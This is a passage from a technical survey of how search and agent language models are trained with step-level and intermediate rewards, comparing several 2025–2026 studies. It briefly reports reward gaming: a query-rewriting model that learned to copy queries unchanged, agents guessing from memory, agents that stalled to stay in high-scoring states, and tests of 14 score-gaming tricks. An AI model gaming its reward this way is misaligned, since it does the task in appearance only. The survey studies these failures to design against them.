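The third measure, dependent coverage, counts a fact only when the agent has also found the facts it depends on. In a chain where fact C depends on B and B depends on A, an agent that has found only A and C scores 2/3 on ordinary coverage but 1/3 on dependent coverage. If its next query finds B, both scores rise to 1, so that query earns 1/3 under ordinary coverage and 2/3 under dependent coverage. The 2/3 includes credit for C, which an earlier query found. Dependent coverage therefore withholds credit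 for a lucky find, but may later give it to the wrong query. Like ordinary coverage, it doesn't test whether the agent used the passages.

Even an accurate retrieval score can reward an agent for adding nothing. In *SAGE* (2025), a model meant to improve search queries learned to copy them unchanged, because the search engine already handled most of them well.

### A bonus that did not help

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested answer match as a bonus. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two public question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using both PPO and GRPO. A rollout in the required format received

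correct answer: 1

wrong answer, but a retrieved passage contained the right one: f + b

wrong answer, and no retrieved passage contained the right one: f

f is the reward for correct format (0.2 for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one), and b is the retrieval bonus. Jin and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and used 0.1, which worked best. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key, averaged over seven sets of test questions.

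| Model and method | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The bonus did not significantly improve the results, and larger bonuses made them worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that an agent already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward, since finding relevant passages makes a correct answer more likely. The string match may also push the agent away from better ways of searching that it would have learned from the outcome reward alone.

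Another of their experiments supports the first part of this explanation. When the search engine returned random passages, the 7-billion-parameter model soon stopped searching. With a good engine, it learned to search a reasonable number of times. The reward included no retrieval bonus in either case.

The explanation assumes that the agent can't easily earn the outcome reward without searching. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of about 100 training runs, found that when the searchable collection lacks the needed documents, an agent may earn the reward by guessing from memory. The customer-support agents in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) nearly stopped consulting their knowledge base when the reward depended only on the answer. Their developers then added a retrieval bonus, scaled by the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supported.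 The bonus increased retrieval of relevant sections and modestly reduced made-up statements.

The decline at higher weights may have a simpler cause. Jin and colleagues gave the bonus only when the final answer was wrong, so it reduced the extra reward for answering correctly. For the larger model, turning a retrieved answer into a correct final answer raised the reward by 0.6 without the bonus, and by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

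To see how this can affect GRPO, suppose a group has five rollouts: one answers correctly, two retrieve the answer but respond wrongly, and two find nothing.

| Bonus | Correct answer | Wrong answer, string retrieved | Wrong answer, nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.96 | −0.27 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | +1.06 | +0.68 | −1.21 |

With the larger bonus, training reinforces everything the agent wrote in the two rollouts where it retrieved the answer but still answered incorrectly. Jin and colleagues varied the bonus in PPO runs, where the advantages differ but the gap between the rewards is the same.

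### Credit for the query that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues built their own training questions so they could measure coverage. They took facts from the database Wikidata, matched each to a Wikipedia passage that states it, and combined the facts into 14,000 questions, 11,500 of which require two to four linked steps. Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, in groups of five rollouts. The outcome reward was the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

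Each search earned credit for how far it raised the measure above its previous highest value. Retrieving a passage again therefore earned nothing, and a rollout's credits could not total more than 1, however many searches it made.

They used these credits in two ways. In the added version, they added a quarter of the rollout's total credit to its reward, whether or not the answer was right. In the local version, they left the outcome reward unchanged and compared each search's credit with what the other rollouts earned at the same position, such as their first search. They then used that comparison to adjust the advantage of only the words in the query.

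Suppose the first search queries in five rollouts have coverage of 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.298 (with the small-sample formula that Huang and colleagues use), so the first query gets a local score of +1.57, the second gets +0.45 and the other three get −0.67 each. Under dependent coverage, the lucky 2/3 would become 1/3, and the two successful queries would get +1.10 each. The trainer halves these scores, adjusts them for length and adds them to the outcome advantage. If all five rollouts then answer wrongly, the local scores are the only learning signal.

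The table shows F1 on 3,197 test questions from seven public sets. Multi-step questions need several linked facts.

| Reward | All questions | Multi-step | Single-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 51.25 | 46.26 | 56.65 |
| Answer match, added | 52.66 | 48.38 | 57.28 |
| Coverage, added | 52.64 | 48.40 | 57.22 |
| Dependent coverage, added | 52.82 | 48.05 | 57.99 |
| Answer match, local | 53.51 | 49.33 | 58.03 |
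| Coverage, local | 54.34 | 51.07 | 57.88 |
| Dependent coverage, local | 52.96 | 49.37 | 56.84 |

Local credit for coverage raised the average by 3.09 points, and by 4.81 points on multi-step questions. All six retrieval rewards beat training on the outcome reward alone, and the local version beat the added version for every measure.

The smaller differences, such as the 0.18-point lead of dependent coverage over ordinary coverage in the added version, are not reliable. The random choice of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of up to 0.9 points, and each condition has a single reported result. All six gains also depend on the same baseline, so an unluckily low baseline result would make every retrieval reward look better. The 3-point gain is still large enough to take seriously.

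Huang and colleagues conclude that crediting a fact only when the facts it depends on have also been retrieved helps if the trainer adds the credit to the total reward, and hurts if it assigns the credit locally. The second claim has better evidence, a 1.38-point lead for ordinary coverage, which lacks this requirement. But the two measures rarely disagreed. In a sample of 7,680 training rollouts, ordinary coverage was higher at some point in only 310, or 4%. Because local credit compares the rollouts in a group with one another, these 310 could have affected up to a fifth of the groups. A real effect is therefore possible, but establishing it would take repeated runs.

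The agent trained with local coverage credit also retrieved more evidence. On 1,200 separate questions of the same generated type, its average coverage was 32.0%, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on outcomes alone. It made only slightly more searches (2.55 per question, compared with 2.45). At the same level of coverage, the two agents answered about equally well, so the training seems to have improved what the agent found more than how it used the evidence.

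### What the controls show

Huang and colleagues tested three variations of local credit. The first shuffled the credits among rollouts for the same question at the same search position, so the total credit stayed the same but often went to the wrong query. The second applied local credit only in groups where all rollouts had the same outcome reward, and the third only in groups where the outcome rewards differed. The table shows average F1, which was 51.25 with the outcome reward alone.

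| Measure | Full local credit | Shuffled | Tied groups only | Untied groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 54.34 | 52.22 | 52.07 | 54.02 |
| Answer match | 53.51 | 50.39 | 51.32 | 52.07 |

Shuffling removed about two-thirds of the gain from coverage and turned the gain from answer match into a loss. The benefit therefore depends on assigning each reward to the search that produced it, not just on making larger or more varied updates to the queries.

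The test probably understates how much this matters, because a random shuffle leaves some credits where they were. On average, one credit stays in place, which is a fifth of the credits in a group of five. Swapping the credits of two equally good queries also changes little. This may explain why shuffled coverage still scored about a point above the outcome reward alone, although the difference could also be chance.

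Credit in tied groups alone kept 0.82 of the 3.09-point gain in coverage and almost none of the gain in answer match. Credit in untied groups alone kept 2.77 of the 3.09 points for coverage, but only 0.82 of the 2.26 points for answer match. The results for tied groups go against the usual argument for intermediate checks, which is that they make groups in which every rollout fails useful for training. If that were the main benefit, credit in tied groups alone should have kept most of the gain.

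One reason is that failed searches often don't differ in what they found. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, every rollout in 183 groups scored zero. The rollouts differed in answer match and dependent coverage in only 35 of these groups. In the other 148, all five rollouts ended with the same retrieval score.

In untied groups, local credit can distinguish a useless query from an excellent one in the same rollout, which the outcome reward can't do. But both restrictions also reduced the total credit, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much each kind of group contributed.

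### Why the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues used a different measure, method of assigning credit, model and set of training questions from Jin and colleagues. The two papers are most comparable in the condition where Huang and colleagues added answer match to the total reward.

In a third experiment, described in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions within a conversation. They added half of a retrieval score to the reward, whether or not the answer was right. For short answers, this score was also answer match. Removing the retrieval score from the training of their 7-billion-parameter agent lowered performance on all four test sets. The table compares the three experiments, all of which used GRPO.

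| | Jin and colleagues, 7B | Huang and colleagues, answer match added | Mo and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the bonus applies | Only after a wrong answer | Always | Always |
| Largest bonus | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 |
| Training questions | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | Generated, mostly multi-step | Conversations |
| Change in exact matches | −1.0 points | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |

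The figure for Mo and colleagues comes from TopiOCQA, their test set with short answers. On their other three sets, F1 rose much more, by 12 to 16 points, but scores from a language model judge rose by only 2 to 4 points. Much of the gain in F1 may come from longer answers that share more words with the long reference answers.

All three experiments in the last row checked whether retrieved passages contained the answer, used no annotated evidence for this reward, and added the bonus to the total reward. Differences in the measure, annotated evidence or local credit therefore can't explain why their results have different signs. The model alone is also an unlikely explanation, because Mo and colleagues used one of the same family and size as Jin and colleagues.

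The remaining possible explanations are the rule for when the bonus applies, the training questions and chance. A bonus that applies only after wrong answers always narrows the reward gap between success and failure. If the bonus always applies, a successful rollout that retrieved the answer keeps its full lead over a failed one that also did. Huang and colleagues checked this on saved rollouts from other runs and found that adding a quarter of the answer-match score reversed the order of only 1.5% of pairs with different outcome rewards.

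This difference explains the harm from large bonuses better than it explains the lack of a gain at 0.1, where the gap shrinks only from 0.6 to 0.5. Training on easier questions could also matter, because finding the right passage is most of the task on a single-step question, and the outcome reward already reflects it. Part of the disagreement may also be noise, since the results differ by only about 3 points and the experiments report one result per setting.

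Each paper makes controlled comparisons only within its own experiments. Jin and colleagues conclude that intermediate retrieval rewards are unnecessary, but they show only that their particular bonus did not help. Huang and colleagues held the model, questions and training budget fixed while changing the measure and the way of assigning credit, but local credit may also have made the updates stronger. Settling the disagreement would require training the same model on the same questions, with the bonus given either regardless of the final answer or only when it is wrong, and repeating each run several times. The question matters in practice because developers still restrict such bonuses to wrong answers. For example, *SIGHT* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 for evidence that contains the answer, but only if the final answer earns nothing.

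### Measuring how much a search tells the model

A passage can contain the answer string without making the answer any clearer. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, instead measure whether the retrieved passages make the model more confident in the correct answer. For each search, they compute

information gain = log p(correct answer | retrieved passages) − average of log p(correct answer | random passages)

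Here p is the probability that the current policy assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens on the log scale. The random passages come from searches for other questions. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.5 after the real passages and 0.1 after each set of random ones, the gain is log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61. The trainer adds a multiple of the gain to the advantage of the words in the query. Unlike evidence coverage, the gain requires only the answer key.

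The measure needed several corrections before it could guide training. If the model already knows the answer, even a perfect search adds little, and the passages can slightly lower its confidence, so the trainer ignores gains between −0.5 and 0.5. When negative gains counted in full, the model could learn never to search, which avoided every penalty, so the trainer multiplies them by 0.1. It also compresses gains above 3, because a few extreme values could otherwise dominate an update. Finally, it divides the credit by the length of the query. Otherwise every word would receive the full bonus, and the model could get more credit by writing needlessly long queries.

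With these corrections, Qwen2.5-3B answered 43.0% of questions across seven test sets with an exact match. The strongest method that rewarded only whole rollouts reached 41.4%, and GiGPO, which also credits single steps, reached 42.1%. These leads are small, and some of the competing results come from other papers. But Liang and colleagues kept an existing whole-rollout bonus for notes that contain the answer, so the comparison suggests that also crediting single queries can improve results.

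Information gain is still a proxy. A passage that mentions the right answer for an unrelated reason may raise that answer's probability just because the model can copy it. The measure also changes as the policy learns. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes R-Search, which avoids this second problem by having a separate model, fixed during training, answer the question from the evidence the agent wrote down.

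### Replaying a search with a different choice

A trainer can avoid these proxies by testing whether a search changed the final result. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this by returning to a saved point in a rollout and continuing from it twice, once with the action the agent chose and once with a different permitted action. The same frozen copy of the policy finishes both attempts, and the difference between their final scores is the credit for the chosen action. An attempt scores 1 only if its answer is correct and it cites every supporting passage.

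A search that returns the answer string but doesn't help the agent gets no credit on average, but a single comparison is very noisy. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time after the chosen query and 40% of the time after the alternative. The true credit is 0.2, but one pair of independent attempts gives −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 48 pairs. Meng and colleagues reduce the noise by using the same random draws in both attempts where they can.

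Replaying every action would be too expensive, so a second model predicts the credit and the trainer replays only some actions. If d is the prediction, D is the difference found by replaying and q is the probability of choosing that action for a replay, the credit is

replayed action: d + (D − d)/q

other action: d

With d = 0.1, D = 1 and q = 0.25, a replayed action gets 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7. The average over the random choice is 0.25 × 3.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1.0, which equals D. The prediction can therefore be wrong without biasing the average credit, but the corrections become very large when replays are rare.

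Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight random seeds per method. The table shows the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly and with complete evidence.

| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 29.5 |
| Replays without the correction | 52.5 | 33.0 |
| Replays with the correction | 56.7 | 36.8 |

The methods in the lower two rows had the same access to replays, so the gain of about 4 points comes from how the trainer used them. This comparison used eight seeds, so it is stronger evidence than the single results in the other studies. The advantage builds up over many updates. After one update from the same starting point and the same replays, the method's lead over another way of using them was 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither lead was distinguishable from zero.

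The method still depends on accurate verdicts. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the MuSiQue score fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same as the method scored without the correction (30.1%). Replays also require the trainer to restore the exact state of every tool, which is possible with a local document collection but difficult on the live web.

### Longer searches

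The agents that Huang and colleagues trained made two or three searches per question. The agent in *Rufus-Air* (2026) can make up to 100 tool calls in a training rollout. Its developers give no positive reward to rollouts with fewer than two successful calls, to keep the agent from answering purely from memory.

Answer match becomes less accurate as searches get longer, because the agent has more chances to retrieve the answer string by accident. If each irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of containing the string and each search returns three passages, an agent that finds nothing useful has about a 7% chance of earning the credit after two or three searches and a 95% chance after 100. Coverage is safer because it requires particular passages, but annotating all the evidence is much harder for a long research task than for a question built from four known facts.

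Local credit may also work less well later in a rollout. Comparing the first searches of five rollouts makes sense because all five agents have the same information. By the fortieth search, one agent may be checking a date while another is still looking for the right person, so it is hard to tell which query was better by comparing them.

*Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from longer rollouts. It trained a 20-billion-parameter agent, with a limit of 40 turns, to search for documents and select the best ones for another model to use. The reward at the end of the rollout credited relevant documents found anywhere in the search as well as those in the final selection. In one run, the agent learned to issue many searches at once but neglected to select and verify what it found. The share of relevant documents in its final selection levelled off at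 about 53%.

Adding a bonus for using a wider range of tools raised this share to about 60%, although it improved more slowly at first. Each version was run once, and the bonus doesn't measure whether the agent chose the right documents. But the result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that, on short questions, retrieval credit improved the evidence an agent collected without clearly improving how the agent used it.

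## Step checks computed from a known solution

Measuring a search agent's coverage requires someone to annotate the evidence for every question. A program can replace the annotator if the task is a puzzle with a known solving method, or if the developers built the task from its answer. Such checks have almost no errors in what they measure, so they show how much crediting individual steps can achieve when there is little noise.

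### A puzzle solver as a judge of moves

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B on three puzzle games. After each move, a solver for the game works out which moves it ranks first from that position. A top-ranked move earns 1, any other legal move 0, and an illegal or unreadable one −1. The ranking depends on the game:

- In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. A search finds the shortest solutions from the current position, and every move that begins one of them ranks first.
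- In Sudoku, the program knows the unique solution. It ranks first the correct digit for any cell where only one digit is possible or, if there is no such cell, for the cells with the fewest possibilities. Other correct digits earn 0 and wrong ones −1.
- In Minesweeper, the program counts the mine layouts that fit the visible numbers. Uncovering a certainly safe cell or flagging a certain mine ranks first. If neither is possible, the least risky guess does.

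The Minesweeper solver has no access to the locations of the hidden mines, so it gives a sensible guess full marks even if the guess hits a mine. An outcome reward would penalize the whole game.

At each position, the model writes four answers. The trainer scores them, subtracts the average score from each, and rescales the results across the batch. It then plays one of the best-scoring moves and repeats the process from the new position. Winning the game adds no reward. Because all four answers are for the same position, comparing them is fair however long the game has lasted, unlike comparing late queries in long searches.

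The table shows the percentage of games won. VinePPO, the other method in the comparison, evaluates a position by having the model play on from it several times.

| Game | Untrained | GRPO, outcome only | VinePPO | Solver-scored moves | Solver playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

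VinePPO probably failed on Sudoku because the untrained model never finished a puzzle. Playing on from any position would nearly always fail, so the outcomes could not distinguish good positions from bad ones. The solver avoids this problem, and it adds only about a second of computing time to each Sokoban update and a few milliseconds in the other games.

Each figure is an average over 500 games played by one trained model, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. The leads over GRPO are probably too large to be due to chance alone.

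### Steering the model towards good positions

Playing the best of four moves also changes which positions the model practises on. If the model chooses a top-ranked move 30% of the time, at least one of four moves will be top-ranked 76% of the time. Over ten moves, the chance of playing only top-ranked moves rises from about 6 in a million to 6%. The model therefore practises on late positions that it would almost never reach alone, but it doesn't get this help in the final test.

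The two methods also used different amounts of computing. For each update, the solver-based method started 64 games and generated four answers per position, while GRPO played 32 games eight times each. Both produced 256 answers to opening positions, but the number of later answers depended on how long the games lasted, and Yuan and colleagues did not equalize the totals.

In Sokoban, the model won 28.4% of games with the full method and 22.6% with solver-scored moves but without the steering and the same-position comparison. About two-thirds of the lead over GRPO remained without those two features. Yuan and colleagues removed them together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The 6-point difference is also uncertain, since results varied by 3 to 5 points between sets of 100 games.

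A developer with a solver could instead train the model to imitate the solver's moves. Yuan and colleagues show that, with a yes-or-no judge, their update initially points in the same direction as the update from imitating the model's own approved moves. They did not compare their method with direct imitation of the solver, which might have done as well.

### When the judge errs

In two further Sokoban runs, the researchers randomly flipped the scores of legal moves between 1 and 0. The model won 14.6% of games with 20% of scores flipped and 16.8% with 40% flipped. Theory predicts the opposite order, because J among legal moves was 0.6 in the first run and 0.2 in the second, but the difference in win rates is within the variation between evaluations. The drop from 28.4% is much larger. Flipping 20% of the scores removed more than half of the gain from training, whereas Plesner and colleagues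 found that flipping all the scores in 20% of groups on short Python problems lowered performance by less than a point.

The design of the method may explain this sensitivity. If none of four legal answers is top-ranked, an exact judge scores them equally and the trainer discards the group. With 20% of scores flipped, the scores differ in 59% of such groups, and the update then reinforces arbitrary moves. Errors can also make the trainer play worse moves. When one of four legal answers is top-ranked, the trainer always plays it with an exact judge, but only 62% of the time if it chooses by the noisy scores.

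The paper also proves a limit on how far errors can distort an update. Let V be 1 if the judge approves a move and 0 otherwise. The update direction is the average of V × ∇log π, where ∇log π is the change to the model that would make the move more likely. A wrong verdict changes V by 1. If a share ε of verdicts is wrong and ∇log π never has a length above G, then

‖update with errors − correct update‖ ≤ G × ε

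With 5% wrong verdicts, the update is off by at most 0.05G. This limit depends only on how many verdicts are wrong, so it is the same for systematic and random errors. Systematic errors can bring the update's error close to the limit if they all push the model in the same direction, while random flips at rates below 50% only shrink the average update.

The proof also assumes that errors don't affect which positions the model sees, so it doesn't account for the steering. It covers updates averaged over steps. If a trainer instead sums the updates from 200 steps, the same 5% error rate allows a distortion of up to 10G.

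### A stronger model in place of the solver

Few agent tasks have a solver, so Yuan and colleagues tried a substitute on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which the agent can look up and change records. At each point, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed three suitable next actions. Qwen3-8B scored 1 if its action matched any of them, 0 for another valid action and −1 for an invalid one. A program compared the tool calls, and a language model compared the messages. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

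| Tasks | Untrained | GRPO, outcome only | Matching the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, held out (23 tasks) | 26.1 | 34.8 | 46.4 |
| Retail, held out (53 tasks) | 41.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 |
| Telecom, no training (114 tasks) | 20.2 | 13.5 | 22.5 |

The gains on held-out tasks are encouraging, though 12 points on 23 airline tasks is fewer than three tasks. The stronger model also had help that an ordinary grader would lack. It was given the customer's hidden scenario, the grading criteria and the reference actions, and the training set included only tasks that it had solved in all four attempts. The step check therefore still came from a known solution, which the stronger model adapted to the conversation, so the result doesn't show that a model can judge steps reliably without the answer.

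### Building tasks backward from the answer

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, extended exact checking to longer computer work by generating the tasks themselves. One task asks the agent to build a clean sales database from six months of messy shop records. A program creates it as follows:

1. It generates a complete and correct set of customers, products and sales.
2. It writes these records to ordinary files and confirms that it can recover the originals from them.
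3. It damages the files according to a list drawn up in advance, for example by duplicating records or removing some of them.
4. It gives the agent the damaged files and the instructions, and keeps the original records as the answer key.

The program has the right result without solving the task, and it only applies damage that an agent can undo using the files available to the agent. Coding agents wrote the generating programs, but no language model helps generate or grade the tasks.

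The collection contains 1,170 environments in seven fields, including data engineering, security and quantum computing. Gemini 3.6 Flash took a median of 12.4 minutes and 41 tool calls per attempt on a sample of them. An untrained Qwen3.8-27B solved about 3% of the environments.

The answer key also covers intermediate results. For the sales database, the program separately scores parts such as the table of sales, the links between tables and the monthly totals. Each part has a weight, and its credit can't exceed the score of any part it depends on. Suppose three parts form a chain, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and separate scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.9. The progress score is

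0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52

Without the cap, it would be 0.77 and include credit for totals that happened to look right even though the sales table beneath them was mostly wrong.

Hu and colleagues accepted an environment only if 14 ways of gaming the score, such as submitting empty files or a copy of the input, all scored zero. They also kept the code for the progress score separate from the code for the final check, so that a bug in one would not carry over to the other.

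### Rewarding progress at every turn

The trainer pays each turn a quarter of the change in the progress score Φ, plus 1 at the end if the submitted work passes. Over a rollout, these payments add up to

reward = (1 if the work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

This is potential-based shaping in which the final state keeps its potential, so it amounts to partial credit. In 192 rollouts on versions of the sales task, no agent submitted a passing database. The outcome reward alone would therefore have given no training signal in any of the 24 groups, but the progress scores differed within every group. In one rollout, the agent built the complete database but ran out of space before submitting it.

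A passing rollout earns at least 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. But training compares averages over many rollouts, and the less successful policy can have the higher average. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failed rollouts average a progress score of 0.9. It earns 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33 on average. A policy that passes 20% of the time but makes no progress when it fails earns only 0.25. Hu and colleagues show that this kind of reversal can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

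Step credit also depends on when progress happens. For each turn, the trainer adds up the rewards from that turn onward and subtracts the group's average at the same turn number. If two failed rollouts each complete half the work, one at turn 10 and the other at turn 40, their total rewards are equal. But at turn 20 the first rollout has no more rewards to come, so its actions get less credit than the second's. The credit for individual actions can therefore be inaccurate even when the progress score is exact.

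Hu and colleagues trained three models with this reward. They tested the models on 18 computing and maths tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark the training tasks were modelled on, and on Terminal-Bench, a series of command-line benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in one attempt before and after training.

| Base model | Agents' Last Exam (18 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 3.0 (22 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (18 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) |
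|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 → 7 | – | – | 17.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 → 16 | 9 → 14 | 4 → 10 | 76.4 → 79.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 20 → 27 | 29 → 37 | – |

Every score rose, including those on Terminal-Bench, which was not used to design the tasks. With five attempts per task, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks, up from 17%, an increase from three tasks to five. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solve 28% with five attempts, but they reach that score with a single attempt.

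### Progress rewards compared with final-only rewards

These gains could come from the tasks, the progress reward or both. Hu and colleagues separated the two by training the 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards. The average score in the next table includes partial credit on the 18 benchmark tasks.

| Reward | Average score, one attempt | Solved at least once in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
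|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.25 | 6% | – |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Change in progress, plus final result | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 |
| Whole progress score every turn, plus final result | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 |

The benefit to the model's ability is small and uncertain, because the rise from 6% to 11% is only one more task and every run used the same training seed. The saving in computation is better supported, because a trainer that rewards only the final result must keep replacing groups in which every rollout fails. Giving agents the whole progress score as a reward every turn led more of them to use up their space without submitting, which is consistent with an incentive to stay in a high-scoring state.

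Another experiment suggests that reliable answers matter too. When GPT-5.6 wrote the final checks from files the agent could see, without access to the answer key, the trainer discarded 88% of the sampled groups. The trained model scored 0.24, no better than the untrained one.

A developer who knows the intermediate answers doesn't have to reward them. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) linked school maths problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem. It rewarded only the last answer but trained on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Training only on chains of five brought no improvement on long chains. Starting with short tasks gives the model successes to learn from, which is also the main purpose of a progress reward.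 This approach works only if the long task has useful shorter versions.

### Checkpoints from a model that has done the task

*Explorer-Zero* creates tasks and checkpoints without a hand-written generating program. One model explores the environment, completes a task it chooses, and then describes the task. Whenever it finishes part of the task, it can save the state of the environment as a checkpoint. A second model then attempts the task, and a program compares the states it reaches with the saved ones. The second model earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds, or the fraction of checkpoints it reached if it fails. These subtask rewards reduced the share of zero-reward rollouts in AppWorld.

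Liu and colleagues compared this method with a version without subtasks. Using subtasks, the success rate rose from 65.7% to 84.3% on ALFWorld, from 24.7% to 42.9% on the science simulation ScienceWorld, and from 45.8% to 59.7% on AppWorld. Training on AppWorld's human-written tasks gave a success rate of 62.7%. Differences in the generated tasks may again explain part of these gains.

The comparison of states is exact, but a model selects which states to save and can select poor ones. In one example, the task was to create a playlist and add four named songs, but the three checkpoints were logging in, looking through the user's music, and creating the empty playlist. An attempt that reached all three but added no songs could score 1, the same as a success. More precise matching would not fix this, because no checkpoint covers adding the songs.

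### Tracing the final check back to actions

Many final checks already consist of several smaller ones. If an ALFWorld task is to heat an egg and put it on the countertop, the program has to establish that the object is an egg, that it is hot, and that it is in the right place. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use these separate facts to assign credit. Their trainer takes three steps:

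1. It records which action changed, revealed or finalized each fact.
2. In a failed rollout, it looks for a small set of facts that would have raised the final score if they had been right. In a successful one, it looks for facts that would have lowered the score if they had been wrong. This only requires recalculating the check, not running the agent again.
3. It divides the credit for those facts among the linked actions and adds a limited correction to the rollout's ordinary advantage.

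If the agent finds the egg but puts it in the wrong place, picking up the egg can get a positive correction and the final placement can get a negative one. Actions without a link keep the rollout's ordinary advantage.

The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description.

| How the trainer assigned credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
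|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Links shuffled among actions | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Direct reward for the separate facts | 88.6 | 78.2 |
| Only the finalizing action, such as buying | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| Full method | 93.7 | 83.6 |

These results are averages over three training seeds, so they are more reliable than most results on step credit. Shuffling the links removed nearly all the gain, so the benefit depends on crediting the right actions, as Huang and colleagues found for search queries. Rewarding the facts directly produced about two-thirds of the gain.

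The method makes no correction when a rollout's ordinary advantage is zero. It therefore can't help when all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, the case where the progress score in *TEV* helps most.

The method also could not link every relevant fact to an action. It linked about 92% in ALFWorld, 89% in WebShop, and 85% to 87% in two customer-service domains, and gave no credit when the link was unclear. A link shows that an action affected something the final check examined, but the task might have succeeded without that action. Adapting each benchmark took Li and colleagues 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours.

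### The price of exactness

Exact step checks exist only for tasks with a known answer that a program can recognize. When selecting tasks to imitate, Hu and colleagues excluded any that depend on live services, images or sound, or that have open-ended instructions such as "improve this". Designing a product, writing a report and investigating an unexplained failure have no known answer to check against, so developers who want step rewards for them usually use model-based graders. Even a repository repair with a reference fix has no list of correct intermediate states, because programmers can search, test and edit in many orders.

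An exact check can also penalize a valid alternative. In Sudoku, suppose two of the model's four answers are top-ranked digits and the other two are correct digits in cells that the solver would fill later. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so subtracting the average leaves the two later digits with −0.5 each. Training then makes them less likely, even though each brings the puzzle closer to completion. In Sokoban, the first move of a slightly longer solution is penalized in the same way.

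These are systematic false negatives. In the arithmetic experiments, such errors mostly slowed learning, because the models could find another accepted form of the right answer. Checks from the puzzle solvers also always accept at least one route to a solution. The harm would be greater if that route were harder for the model to follow than the one it had found. The shortest Sokoban solution, for example, may require more exact planning than a longer one.

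Checking the state instead of the move removes much of this problem. In *TEV*, two agents that reach the same files by different methods earn the same total. *Explorer-Zero* treats two apples as interchangeable if the task only requires an apple. But when a subtask is to find information, the agent must repeat the recorded action or call and obtain the same value, so finding the same fact another way earns nothing.

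State checks also need agreement on the correct state. Hu and colleagues keep a *TEV* environment only if two independently written solving programs produce identical output files. This guards against unclear instructions and keeps correct work from failing the check, but it excludes tasks with several good results.

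## Model-based graders of steps and partial work

A language model that reads the work can try to tell better steps from worse ones, even when the task has no known answer. Developers use two kinds of grader for this. A process reward model is trained to score single steps. A prompted grader is a language model that scores the work against written criteria, often called a rubric.

### How a model scores a step

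A process reward model reads the task and the steps so far, then gives the latest step a number, often an estimate of the probability that it is correct. Training one requires labelled steps. People can write the labels, but this is slow, so researchers often let a model finish the attempt several times from the same step and use the fraction that succeed as the label. If two of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets 0.25. The label also depends on how capable the finishing model is, so a correct but demanding step gets a low label if that model can't complete the work.

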